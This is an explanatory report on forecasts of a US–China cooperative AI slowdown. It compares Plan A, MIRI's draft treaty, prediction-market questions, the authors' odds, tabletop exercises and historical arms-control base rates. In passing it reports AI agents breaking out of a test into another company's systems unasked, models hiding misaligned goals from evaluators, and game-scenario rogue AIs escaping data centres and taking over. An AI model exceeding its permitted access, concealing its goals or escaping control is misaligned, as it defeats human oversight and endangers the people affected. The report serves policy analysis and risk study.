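# Estimating the chance that countries cooperate to slow AI development, and why the estimates are low

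## What a cooperative slowdown is, and what would count as success

A cooperative slowdown is an agreement between the main artificial intelligence (AI) powers to develop advanced AI more slowly than they could, with each able to check that the others are keeping to it. The main powers are the United States, home of the leading AI companies, and China, whose companies follow some months behind. No such agreement exists. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published a detailed proposal for one in July 2026. Its own members give that proposal, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. To judge that estimate, readers need to know exactly which outcomes it covers.

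### Frontier AI, takeoff and the case for delay

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these systems by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model for customers, called inference, also takes chips. This computing power is called compute, and most of it is in large data centres.

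Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that superintelligence means AI that beats the best humans at every task and is also faster and cheaper than they are. Nobody has built it, but the leading companies openly say they are trying. The quickest way to get there is probably to automate AI research. Models already write much of the code at these companies. If they become able to do all of the research without human help, each generation can build the next, and progress may become very fast. Analysts call that period the takeoff. Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff is the end of 2028, and he guesses that superintelligence would follow within about a year.

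In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he ranked five dangers he sees in this. The gravest is that humans may lose control of the systems. The second is that whoever controls them may gain enormous power over everyone else. Third, rival states that expect to fall hopelessly behind may go to war. Fourth, nearly all jobs may disappear, and with them much of ordinary people's political power. Fifth, terrorists may use AI to make weapons, and he worries most about biological ones.

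More time would let governments and researchers do more about each of these before the danger arrived. The case for more time is strongest for loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. People noticed that failure, but a more capable model with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers cannot count on tests to expose the fault in time. Getting from present models to superintelligence will probably take several changes of method, and any of them might force developers to stop and redo earlier work. Kokotajlo thinks three months is hopelessly short for this, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans did the research without AI help.

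All of this assumes that superintelligence is near and extremely powerful. Many informed people disagree. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible and sees a wide divide over whether superintelligence implies near-omnipotence, which Lee doubts. Mowshowitz agrees with the AI Futures Project on the premise, but he concedes that anyone who rejects it should oppose a slowdown and say so. The politicians who would have to sign a deal are divided on the same point, so the disagreement affects how likely a deal is as well as whether it is a good idea.

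### Plan A and its alternatives

*AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, presents a proposal called Plan A as a year-by-year story. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in time, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Plan A rests on four principles: buy time, publish the research, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible.

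To buy time, the two governments would forbid the runaway automation of AI research and let progress continue at roughly the pace of recent decades. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes a ceiling on AI capability that both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these expert-level AIs to work on making more advanced systems safe. If this turns out to be harder than they hoped, the pause continues.

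Companies would also have to publish what happens in the data centres where they train models. In *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo told Axios that this means "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model. Customers' conversations would stay private. Publishing the rest would let outside scientists object to a dangerous training method while a company was still using it, and let each government see whether the other was cheating.

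Open research and a slower pace would let more companies in more countries catch up with the leaders. This is deliberate, because the project is meant to avoid a world in which one government or a few executives control all of the best systems and nobody else knows what those systems have learned to do.

Plan A includes reversibility because chips keep accumulating during a slowdown. If the deal collapsed, both countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, and Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes AI research about three times faster. The plan would therefore let each side destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began, for instance with kill switches.

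The slowdown is relative. In the scenario, the economy still grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Kokotajlo says Plan A is a pause in one sense and very much not a pause in another.

The scenario has the next American president choosing in 2029 between Plan A and four other courses.

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China | Delay to superintelligence |
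|---|---|---|---|
| D, race | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | No | None |
| C, burn the lead | Adds modest safeguards, but stays ahead of China | No | A few months |
| B, hold China back | Does the same, and also slows China through export controls, sabotage or even strikes | No | Somewhat longer than under C |
| A, cooperative slowdown | Slows down together with China, and each checks the other | Yes | About ten years |
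| S, shut it all down | Agrees with China to create no new models, while existing ones stay in use | Yes | As long as the deal holds |

The delay under Plan C is small because the American lead is small. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that lead at about six months, and a president who refuses to let China pass cannot delay for longer than that. Plans B, C and D may also be fallbacks after talks fail. In the project's short scenarios for these plans, negotiations take place but fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. The table leaves out the possibility that the United States slows down alone and China follows without a deal. Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the agreement with China, because he thinks serious American regulation would make an agreement easier to reach.

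The project has some sympathy for Plan S but does not recommend it, because it expects a shutdown to be unstable and hard to win support for. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, leans toward Plan S. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, and thinks the best chance for it is that it might turn up evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

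### A stricter agreement: MIRI's draft halt

MIRI had already published a full draft treaty for such a halt, with commentary, in November 2025 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Training runs would be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Governments would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and would approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing systems were trained with more than the 10^24 limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

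A limit on compute would not by itself stop AI capability from rising. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit four years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 80 times as much compute today (3^4 = 81). MIRI's team therefore also wants to restrict research on training methods, though it admits that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

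The two proposals differ in kind as well as in strictness. Under Plan A, companies publish their frontier research, and other countries get help reaching the frontier. MIRI's draft would make companies stop most of that research, because MIRI wants nobody to advance the frontier. The time scales also differ. The draft treaty could stay in force for decades, until researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) and broadly agreed on which methods work. MIRI's team thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. It accepts that the world would forgo useful AI and that the United States would give up its lead, and it says the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

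Anyone estimating the chance of a cooperative slowdown has to decide whether a halt of this sort counts as one. "Plan A or anything stricter" includes Plan A, so it is at least as likely as Plan A alone.

### Five levels of success

If Washington and Beijing announced a deal tomorrow, it might or might not be the event forecasters were estimating, depending on which of the following they meant.

1. The governments sign a deal.
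2. The deal takes effect, and each side can verify what the other is doing.
3. Frontier AI measurably advances more slowly than it would have without the deal.
4. The deal lasts long enough to serve its purpose.
5. The outcome is good.

A signature is the easiest of these to observe, but cooperation may not start with one. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact while still spying on one another, rather than to a treaty that leaders sign before going home. Cooperation of that sort could be working long before anyone signed a formal text. Governments can also sign an agreement and then never ratify it, or never let inspectors in, which is the more familiar failure.

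It is much harder to establish that a deal slowed progress, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without it. AI could advance less in some year because chips ran short or an idea failed, and people would credit the deal. It could also advance quickly under a deal that was working, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways a government can cause delay. It can throttle progress directly, for example with a cap on training compute, or it can impose a safety rule that happens to slow companies down. An outsider can check a cap, but measuring the delay from a safety rule requires an estimate of how fast the companies would have gone without it.

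A slowdown of roughly a decade would be long enough under Plan A, while MIRI may want several decades. Alexander thinks a slowdown can be too slow, partly because he expects a deal stretched over fifty years would probably fall apart. He takes arms control as the precedent. START and its successor New START, the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, together held for a few decades, but New START broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years.

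Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that a deal that collapses could leave the world worse off than no deal. Under Plan A, software progress pauses from about 2030, while compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, or ten thousandfold in all. If Kokotajlo's rule of thumb held over such a wide range, which is far from certain, a takeoff that began after a collapse in 2040 would run about a hundred times faster than one in 2030. The project's answer is to destroy the new data centres. Whether or not that would work, the objection shows why forecasters should not treat the signing of a deal as a rough proxy for its success.

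A lasting deal doesn't guarantee a good result either. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15% even if Plan A happens. Soares is more pessimistic and expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead.

Each level on this path is no more likely than the one before it, because a deal has to take effect before it can slow AI development, and has to slow it before the deal's duration matters. The overall chance that AI turns out well is separate, because AI might also turn out well without a deal.

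### How one question's wording changes the event

Forecasting sites require people to write such distinctions down in each question's resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer was YES or NO. On a prediction market, users trade on whether an event will happen, and others read the price as a probability.

A question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, resolves YES if "the AI safety community" achieves a significant global slowdown in frontier AI development by 31 December 2027. At least two of these three conditions must be met: three of the top five AI-producing countries have signed a formal agreement to limit or pause certain types of AI development; three of the top five AI companies have publicly committed to significant voluntary slowdowns and carried them out; and three of the top five countries have put up substantial regulatory barriers.

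A slowdown between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would resolve NO even if it were fully verified, unless a third country joined. A deal between the two has too few signatories to meet the treaty condition, and new laws in only those two countries fail the regulatory condition for the same reason. That leaves only the condition on companies, and meeting one condition is not enough. The question could resolve YES without a treaty or any verification if three companies held back voluntarily and three governments passed strict laws. Those governments would not have to include the United States or China.

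The deadline has just as large an effect. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal comes in 2029, so someone certain that events would follow it exactly should still bet NO if the question's deadline is earlier. The same problem affects any estimate taken from a Metaculus question on whether the two countries will agree to limit frontier AI "before 2029".

The Manifold criteria also require an explicit link to AI safety, so a slowdown meant to protect jobs or steady the military balance might not qualify. Somebody has to decide what counts as "significant", "substantial" or a "material" change of pace, and traders are partly betting on that person's judgement. The criteria don't specify how long the slowdown must last.

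A stricter question avoids some of these problems. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which runs to the end of 2033, has separate tests for what the measure restricts, which systems it covers, who takes part and how they enforce it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person can.) If the intent to enforce is unclear, the question resolves NO by default. But the test for who takes part can be met in two ways. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom can all adopt the moratorium, or a smaller coalition can adopt it and commit to stopping everyone else through sanctions and perhaps cyber or military means. The second way is closer to Plan B than to Plan A. When the market stood at 23%, that figure combined the two, so the chance of cooperation can't be separated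 out.

Estimates can depend on whether a question asks about signing a treaty or being party to one. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would have signed such a treaty by 2030. On Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), forecasters gave a 19% chance that both would be party to one by then. A state can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it, so the lower number makes sense. But the two forecasts were recorded at different times, and only 19 people had answered the "signed" version, so the wording may explain only a little of the gap. Both questions would also count a treaty that monitored AI without slowing its development.

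### A checklist for a well-posed question

- Which governments must take part? Are the United States and China enough, and does a coalition that coerces China count?
- What is the deadline, and does it fall after the time when a deal could realistically come?
- Must the parties sign a formal treaty, bring it into force or have inspectors at work, or would informal cooperation do?
- What does the deal have to restrict: training compute, capability, research? Does a complete halt count?
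- Slower than what, and who measures it?
- How long must the restriction hold?
- Does the motive matter?
- Who settles doubtful cases, and what is the answer if the evidence is unclear?

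## Published estimates and what each one measures

Most of the published figures, including the 5 to 20% range that 80,000 Hours reports, come from the people who wrote Plan A. On Lawfare's podcast, the host, Kevin Frazier, put Kokotajlo's estimate at 15% when the plan came out in July 2026, and Kokotajlo did not correct him. Kokotajlo has since raised his estimate to 18%. Eli Lifland, another of the plan's six authors, compares the possible plans in a supplement and gives odds for each. Ryuta Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, lists those odds.

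Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Plan A and chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had published his own odds nine months earlier in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). He divided his probability among five levels of political will, the highest of which involves international cooperation. The remaining figures come from Metaculus and Manifold.

| Source and date | Event | Deadline | Method | Chance |
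|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, July 2026 | Plan A or something like it | None | Range of the authors' judgements | 5–20% |
| Hamamoto, 2026 | Plan A, including total research transparency | None | Five authors' separate judgements | 3–15% |
| Lawfare, for July 2026 | Plan A | None | Kokotajlo's judgement | 15% |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Strong international cooperation that buys about ten years | None | Personal judgement | 5% |
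| Metaculus, "signed" question | The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 2030 | 19 forecasters | 35% |
| Metaculus, "party" question (2024) | Both countries are party to such a treaty | 2030 | Forecasters' combined estimate | 19% |
| Manifold | A moratorium on frontier AGI, agreed by the main powers or enforced by a smaller coalition | End of 2033 | Play-money price | 23% |

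The four personal estimates have no calendar deadline, but a deal after the takeoff would be too late to serve Plan A's purpose. Kokotajlo's 15% is therefore more optimistic than it looks. His median date for the takeoff falls just before the scenario's deal in 2029. If no deal could come earlier than that, a deal would need a 30% chance (0.15 ÷ 0.5) in the half of possible futures where the takeoff is later. He may be counting earlier deals, or deals made in a panic once the takeoff has begun.

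### What the authors of Plan A expect instead

Lifland collected odds for each plan from five of the six authors, including himself, and all five think Plan D, the race, is most likely. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, puts it at 50%. Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean say 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. Lifland also estimated how well things would go under each plan if the United States attempted it from early 2029. "Takeover" here means that AI systems with goals of their own take control away from humans.

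| Plan | Chance that it happens (five authors) | Chance of avoiding takeover (Lifland) | Chance of a great future (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cooperative slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B, hold China back | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+, slow down by domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C, leading company burns some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D, race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

This table gives 3–15% for Plan A, while 80,000 Hours reports 5–20%, and the wording probably explains part of the gap. Lifland's Plan A requires total research transparency as well as a verified slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks that a major deal with China and making companies go much slower than full speed are both unlikely, but he guesses that the transparency is the least likely part of the plan. A deal that capped compute but let companies keep their secrets would not meet Lifland's definition, though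 it might still count as "something like" Plan A. The rest of the gap may be due to timing, since the interview took place at the end of July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and some of the authors may have raised their estimates by then.

Kokotajlo's figures suggest that he would put the chance of any verified deal with China, including a shutdown, above 15% but probably far below 44%. He gives 15% to Plan A and 30% to Plan D, which leaves 55%. Hamamoto's account doesn't include his exact odds for B, C+ and C, but the lowest that anyone gave those three were 8, 8 and 10%, so he must have put at least 26% on them together. That leaves at most 29% for everything else, including Plan S, the shutdown, which Lifland counts under "Other". The total would reach 44% only if Plan S took all of that 29%, but "Other" also has to cover every future that wasn't named.

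### Greenblatt's odds and the risk under each plan

Greenblatt labels his scenarios A to E, and the letters only partly match those of the AI Futures Project. He sorts the scenarios by how much political will there is to make AI safe, and therefore by how much time developers have for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives them ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with a little compute, and in Plan E, almost nobody tries to make AI safe. He estimated the probability of each scenario and the risk of AI takeover if it happens.

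| Greenblatt's plan | Chance | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 38.15% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and its sum is the overall chance of takeover, about 38%. More than half of that comes from Plan D. Plan A adds little because it is both unlikely and comparatively safe. Readers therefore can't infer how likely an expert thinks a deal is from that expert's overall risk estimate. For example, if Greenblatt doubled Plan A to 10% and took the five points from Plan D, his total would fall only to 36.25%.

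His 2026 figures allow a rough check on whether he has changed his mind. By Hamamoto's account, he puts the takeover risk at about 20% under the AI Futures Project's Plan C and 45% under its Plan D. He gave the same numbers in 2025 for his own Plans C and D, so he seems to regard the two versions as much the same. But the probability he gives to Plan D happening has fallen from 45% to 28%. Some of those 17 points may have gone to Plan C+, which his older scale did not have. At most ten can have gone to Plan A, since none of the five authors put it above 15%. He remains pessimistic about Plan A. When it came out, he wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that it "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile.

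Estimates of the danger under a deal have changed more, or at least differ more. Greenblatt put it at 7% in 2025. Plan A puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 70 to 81%, which implies a risk of 19 to 30%. Kokotajlo's 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A is consistent with the others only if he thinks some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe, or if he was picturing a better-run version of the plan than Lifland asked about. Greenblatt's earlier 7% may also apply to a better-run version, since his scale ties Plan A to high political will, while Lifland averages over good and bad attempts.

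Readers can use these figures to estimate the chance of a deal that doesn't end in disaster. Kokotajlo's numbers give 0.18 × 0.85, or about 15%. The authors' takeover figures lower this to between 12.6 and 14.6%. If only a great future counts, the chance is less than 8% using Lifland's 42%, but that calculation combines two people's estimates, and neither has endorsed the result.

### A hundred tabletop games

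The AI Futures Project also draws evidence from about a hundred tabletop exercises. Each player takes the part of a government, a company or the AIs and tries to do what that actor would realistically do. Most of the games start a few months before AI research becomes fully automated, with no deal in place. They run for six or seven turns, which cover roughly a year.

In these role-playing exercises, the United States and China usually race each other, the American companies race among themselves, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other countries are late to recognize what is happening. The public is very angry but achieves little. By the end there is superintelligence, and whether humans survive depends mostly on whether the person playing the AIs has decided that they are aligned.

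Cooperation does happen in these games. Kokotajlo describes many cases in which presidents let the situation get out of control and agreed to shut everything down only after an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre. By then it was usually too late. In three or four games, though, the players carried out an international agreement to stop and rebuild slowly and openly, much as in Plan A. In each of those games, a rogue AI was the reason for the agreement. When the game ended, that AI was still hiding on scattered computers, and one or both governments were running a small covert project on smuggled chips.

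Four out of about ninety is a little over 4%, close to Greenblatt's 5%, but the match means very little. The games begin too late to include the years in which the authors hope a deal will come, which pushes the rate down. People who spend a day playing out an AI crisis probably take the danger more seriously than real officials do, which pushes the rate up. The AI Futures Project also used some of the early games as research for *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario about a race, so it is not surprising that those games agree with the scenario.

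In about ten further games, the organisers stipulated at the start that Washington and Beijing had informally agreed to something like Plan A. These games went much better on average. They don't measure how likely such an agreement is, but one shows why the definition of the event matters. In that game, the two governments restricted compute without seeing what companies used it for. They made little progress on alignment in several years, then a new administration ended the slowdown and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls that sort of ending roughly twice. Those years would count as a cooperative slowdown but not as Lifland's Plan A.

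### Forecasting sites

The Metaculus and Manifold figures are mostly higher than the personal ones, as expected from the questions' looser wording. They are also weaker evidence than the name "prediction market" suggests. Nineteen people is a small panel, and the question about being party to a treaty dates from 2024, before most of the events that put AI on governments' agendas. Manifold's traders stake play money on a question that may stay open until the end of 2033, so correcting a wrong price earns them little, and the payoff may take years.

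Market prices on this subject have a further distortion, because nobody can collect on a bet after an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. A trader who wants to make money should therefore consider only the futures in which people survive. Suppose the true chance of a deal is 15%, and that catastrophe follows 15% of the time with a deal and 40% of the time without one, always before the question closes. The chance of a deal and survival is then 12.75% (0.15 × 0.85), and the chance of survival without a deal is 51% (0.85 × 0.60). A deal happens in 20% of the futures with survivors (12.75 / 63.75), so the trader should price it at 20% rather than 15%. Few traders can be this consistent, and many don't believe in the catastrophe at all, but to the extent that traders do reason this way, the price overstates the chance of a slowdown.

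### Reducing the figures to one event

The natural event for comparing the estimates is a cooperative slowdown between the United States and China that takes effect, with verification, before the takeoff. No published estimate is for exactly this event, but several imply limits on its probability.

Kokotajlo's 15% and the authors' 3 to 15% are lower bounds on their estimates of a cooperative slowdown, because a verified slowdown without full research transparency would also count. Greenblatt's 5% is a lower bound too, because his scale goes from a delay of one to three years, which the US government secures, to a delay of ten years, which takes international cooperation. A deal with China that held for four years would be a cooperative slowdown, but it isn't clear where he would have put it on that scale.

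The Metaculus figures, by contrast, are upper limits on the chance of a treaty that slows AI development. Any such treaty also controls AI development, so anyone who accepts a 19% chance that both countries will be party to a treaty controlling it by 2030 can't consistently give a higher chance to one that slows it by then. This limit doesn't apply to informal cooperation or to a treaty after 2030. The Manifold price can't serve as an upper or lower limit, because the market counts a moratorium achieved by coercion but doesn't count cooperation that slows development without a moratorium.

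Even with these limits, the 5 to 20% range is a fair statement of what the forecasters believe about the common event, but the estimates don't support anything more precise. Averaging the seven figures in the first table would be meaningless because they describe at least five different events.

### How much weight these judgements can bear

The first four rows of that table rest on the opinions of about half a dozen people. Greenblatt supplied the 2025 figure on his own and is one of the five people behind the 3–15%. Kokotajlo's 15% is the top of that range, and the 5–20% comes from the same team. These people have worked closely together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The forecasters also share a view of the danger that most politicians have never considered, and one of them, Larsen, previously founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety.

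Some of these people have good records in forecasting technology. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a contest on AI developments in 2025, and that Kokotajlo's early essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was remarkably accurate. The AI Futures Project has also publicly graded its own forecasts. According to Hamamoto, it found in February 2026 that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed that *AI 2027* assumed. It had expected a gap of three to nine months between the leading companies, but the actual gap was two months or less. No forecast of a deal to slow AI has ever been scored, though, so nobody has a record on that question, and skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting whether leaders such as Xi Jinping will sign a deal.

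These forecasters' estimates change considerably even in their own field. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median date for automated AI research was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, 2030 by the end of 2025 and 2028 again by August 2026. His estimate of the chance of a deal depends partly on that date and partly on politics, which he thinks nobody can forecast. He says people in Washington know what is feasible now but are bad at guessing what will be feasible once AI has changed the country. Lifland writes that he is "very much not confident" in his precise numbers. With this much uncertainty, an outsider can learn which way Kokotajlo is leaning from the difference between 15% and 18%, but nothing about how likely a deal is.

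Advocacy could bias the estimates upward, because it is hard to win support for a plan with a 1% chance. The AI Futures Project presents its own plan as "plausible enough to aim for". But there is some evidence against such a bias. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that will probably not listen, and someone who believes that has less need to inflate the odds. A low estimate can also help campaigners, because it makes the default look worse and their work more urgent. All five authors rate the plan they recommend as less likely than the one they most want to prevent.

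Selection is the more serious problem. People publish odds on Plan A only if they think the question is worth asking, and most who think so believe that superintelligence is close and dangerous. Anyone who believes that will find it natural for presidents to come to believe it too. One reader who answered the launch post objected to this assumption, arguing that the plan needs political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's whole picture by 2028, and that without that picture politicians see AI and China as two separate issues. Among the most common objections that Mowshowitz collected are that America would never do it, or that China wouldn't. People who think so seldom write down a probability. If they did, many of their figures would presumably fall below 3%, the bottom of the authors' range, so the published numbers for the full Plan A, at least, are more likely to be too high than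 too low.

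## Finding a base rate in past treaties and restraints on technology

Forecasters who distrust their own picture of the future often start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and then adjust it for what is different this time. A base rate is useful here because the published estimates come from a few people who share a view of the danger, whereas anyone can check a historical record. The hard part is choosing the reference class, the set of past events that count as similar.

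### One rule, three starting dates

No binding international limit on frontier AI has existed. Dividing successes by years therefore gives a chance of zero, which must be too low, because every kind of treaty was once unprecedented. Forecasters often use Laplace's rule instead. If something happened in s of the past n years, they estimate its chance next year as (s + 1)/(n + 2), as though the record contained one extra success and one extra failure. The rule assumes that the chance is the same every year and that all values from 0 to 100% were equally plausible before anyone looked at the record.

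After n years with no successes, the chance of a success next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one within k years is k/(n + k + 1). The last column below uses k = 3, which covers the period to the end of 2029, the year the deal happens in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

| Counting from | Years without a limit | Chance next year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first global summit on AI safety, 2023 | 3 | 20% | 43% |
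| The start of UN discussions on autonomous weapons, 2013 | 13 | 6.7% | 18% |
| The founding of AI as a research field, 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 4.1% |

All three rows describe the same absence of a treaty, yet the annual chance in the top row is fourteen times that in the bottom row. Neither is a good estimate. For most of the seventy years, AI could do so little that nobody had a reason to limit it, so those years weren't failed attempts. Three years is too short a record to learn much from. With no record at all, Laplace's rule gives 50%, and the 20% comes entirely from the extra success the rule adds. The figures also cover any binding limit, including one that wouldn't slow frontier AI development.

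It makes more sense to count attempts than years, and states have been attempting to limit each other's weapons for a long time.

### Why rivals seldom limit their arms

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the broadest plausible class, arms races between hostile states. They call arms control "exceedingly rare" but don't count treaties, so their work doesn't provide a percentage. Their evidence is case studies of the American effort to disarm Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but because that figure measures spending, it can't be used as the rate at which arms control fails.

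Two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if both limited their arms. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse the inspections that would make this possible because inspectors would also learn other things, such as where the defences are weak. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. In their view this is not enough, because a state could prove its good behaviour by letting in enough inspectors.

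In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches. Leaving out the discount on future gains, secret arming doesn't pay as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which a cheater stands to lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be after arming successfully than after being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and λ is 20%, the watcher needs at least a 37.5% chance of detecting cheating. If λ alone rises to 30%, the watcher needs a 71% chance. A technology that a cheater can develop quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring.

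If inspectors learn enough, their state gains more by using that knowledge to attack or rearm than by keeping the deal, and the inspected state knows this. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter cheating but low enough to be safe for the inspected state. If inspections posed no such danger, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

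Iraq shows how much harm this can do. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that concealed the programmes and guarded him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

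Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and a shipyard can't hide one. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. Civilian factories could switch quickly to military production, so limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A proposed Cold War freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites were good enough to count missiles without the other side's permission. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, because those missiles had mobile launchers. American negotiators first demanded access anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections on their own soil. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, and the Americans designed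 a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety and size, so the good fit doesn't prove that the same trade-off explains most failures. They claim only that it explains a substantial portion. They also note that most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century, and they suspect this is because of satellites and electronic eavesdropping. If so, a base rate taken from two centuries is too low for today. But they expect agreements to be easier between open societies, and China is not one. On this theory, an AI agreement looks difficult because a secret project might succeed fast and data centres hold commercial and military secrets unrelated to a treaty. Much therefore depends on whether inspectors can check the chips without seeing everything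 they do.

### Whether treaties work once they exist

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a systematic review of treaties' effects in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The team analysed 53 treaties in all. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article on environmental agreements, mistakenly gives the number as 250,000, which is roughly how many treaties there are in the world.

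Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the results by field. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect. Some may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

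For treaties outside trade and finance, the team tested four features that negotiators can include. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This is a problem for proposals like Plan A, which relies heavily on transparency, although transparency in many existing treaties consists of governments reporting on themselves. Plan A also includes a severe form of enforcement, the threat to destroy data centres.

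The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear treaties, the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. Negotiations among fewer countries also seemed to do better (Poirier mentions fewer than about five), which again favours a two-country deal. A group average can also hide a success. Environmental treaties showed no measurable effect as a group, but the Montreal Protocol, which *Lessons for COP30* treats as a notable exception, eliminated 98% of the substances that destroy the ozone layer.

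These results help a forecaster estimate whether a deal, once reached, would slow AI development. They don't measure how often countries reach deals, so using them to lower the estimated chance of a deal as well would count the same evidence twice. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing rather than its entry into legal force, perhaps because the negotiations themselves change what governments do. This finding matters for how a forecaster defines success.

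### Eight attempts compared

| Attempt | Talks | In force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | 1946–49 | Never | The Soviet Union refused |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965–68 | Since 1970 | Most countries never built the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969–71 | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
| Montreal Protocol | 1986–87 | Since 1989 | Near-complete phase-out |
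| START | 1982–91 | 1994–2009 | Both sides cut their arsenals |
| New START | 2009–10 | 2011–26 | Russia suspended it in 2023 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2013–15 | 2016–18 | The United States withdrew |
| Autonomous weapons | Since 2013 | Never | Drafting to finish by 2028 |

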